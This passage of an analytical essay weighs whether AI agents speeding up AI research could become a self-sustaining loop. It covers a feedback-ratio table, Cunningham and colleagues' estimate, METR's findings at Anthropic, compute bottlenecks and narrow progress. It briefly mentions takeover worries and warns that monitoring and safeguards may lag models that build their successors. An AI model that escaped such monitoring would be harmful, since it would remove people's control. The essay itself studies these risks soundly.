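The records from AI laboratories are good evidence for the first premise, but the second is much stronger. Suppose agents help researchers find an improvement worth 10 units, by whatever measure, and the better agents then help find the next one. What happens afterwards depends on the ratio of each improvement to the one before:

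| Ratio | First four improvements | Total after ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10, 6, 3.6, 2.2 | 25 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | 260 |

If every round takes the same time, progress soon dies out at a ratio of 0.6, continues at a steady pace at 1, and accelerates above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this kind of ratio a reproduction number, a term used for epidemics. The ratio depends on the strength of the feedback and on how quickly further research gets harder. It can pass 1 before anyone notices that progress is accelerating, and progress can be fast even when the ratio is below 1, for instance because companies spend more.

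### An estimate of the feedback

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is, in simplified form,

*a* · *b* · *c* > 1

where *a* is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, *b* is how much better models increase that effort, and *c* is how much better algorithms improve the models. They put *a* at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms had both been roughly tripling each year. They put *c* at about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition therefore holds if *b* is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that one extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

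Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had found no clear benefit from AI. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, so the true figure is probably even lower.

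A 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency would add about 0.6 points to the index. At 9% per point, this would raise research productivity by 5% to 6%, which would in time lead to a further efficiency gain of about 5% to 6%. The ratio of the second efficiency gain to the first is nearly 0.6, close to the top row of the table.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but was probably getting stronger. Their numbers are rough because the estimate of *a* uses data from before coding agents were common, and they had almost no direct evidence about *b*. In a July note about the paper (METR, 2026), two of the researchers call the calculation "very loose", give no firm forecast, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

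### What METR's later findings change

The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic makes the first premise much more credible, but it does not show that the ratio is above 1. In the table's top row, an initial improvement of 10 eventually leads to a total of 25. If new staff and chips keep supplying initial improvements at a steady rate, progress ends up 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback, then stops accelerating. We could conclude that the feedback sustains itself only if the pace kept rising without faster growth in staff, chips and other inputs.

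The size of the speedup is also uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

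One finding suggests the feedback loop could be stronger. Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity gain from the best internal model as from Mythos 5. At Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per point, productivity doubles over about five points, so these answers would put the feedback above the threshold if the internal model was fewer than five points better than Mythos 5. But METR gave these informal estimates very little weight.

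Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's official judgment was milder. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mother Jones notes that most people who worry about AI takeover expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

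### Compute and slow experiments

Agents can propose ideas quickly, but researchers have to test them by training models, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labor and experiments matter equally:

speed of research = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

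If agents multiply labor by nine and computing power stays the same, research becomes only three times as fast. Cotra infers from the doubled pace at Anthropic that AI must be speeding up researchers by about ten times, which she notes is close to the 12 times that staff reported. The agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates are rough.

Skeptics can use the same formula to argue that further acceleration will be hard, because each doubling of speed requires four times as much labor. If ideas are an even poorer substitute for experiments than the formula assumes, extra labor could not raise the speed beyond a certain limit. Attempts to measure how well ideas can replace experiments have been inconclusive. According to The Indian Express, METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. This is evidence against a limit in the near future, but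 not against a later one.

Some new methods may also work well only in very large training runs. Agents could then discover better algorithms but be unable to use them until someone built more data centers. Construction depends on power, money and local consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-center projects that developers canceled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

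### Judgment and narrow progress

Agents may also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and cite several researchers who say that AI is so far picking only the low-hanging fruit. If agents can improve only a process that accounts for half the cost of training, even reducing that half to nothing would only cut the total in half. Progress would come in a burst that ends once the other half makes up most of the cost.

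AI agents are still weak at choosing which idea deserves a large experiment. Agents that tried to write AI papers in 2026 abandoned promising directions after poor tests. According to a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, reproduced by ETV Bharat, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But this weakness may be shrinking too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

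Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce general agents, because it only has to improve the abilities that AI research uses. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and think they are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad capabilities are. Models might then advance very quickly in programming and mathematics while remaining poor at work where feedback is slow or data are scarce. This is a new form of the skeptics' reply about narrow progress, and it makes the third premise the hardest to establish.

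That premise could still be true. An agent that is good only at optimizing algorithms might find a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples, which would help them far outside AI research. A narrow loop would also strengthen the direct argument, since agents that are better at programming are probably better at attacking computers.

The fourth premise depends on how much time people have. Slow adoption in the wider economy would delay many of AI's effects, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it would not slow a company's use of its own models to build better ones. It would mainly limit the revenue that pays for more chips. Anthropic warns that if AI systems can fully build their successors, the ways people secure and monitor them will matter much more. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards take time to design and test. If models improve twice as fast, a safeguard that takes two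 years to develop will have to work on models that would otherwise have been four years away.
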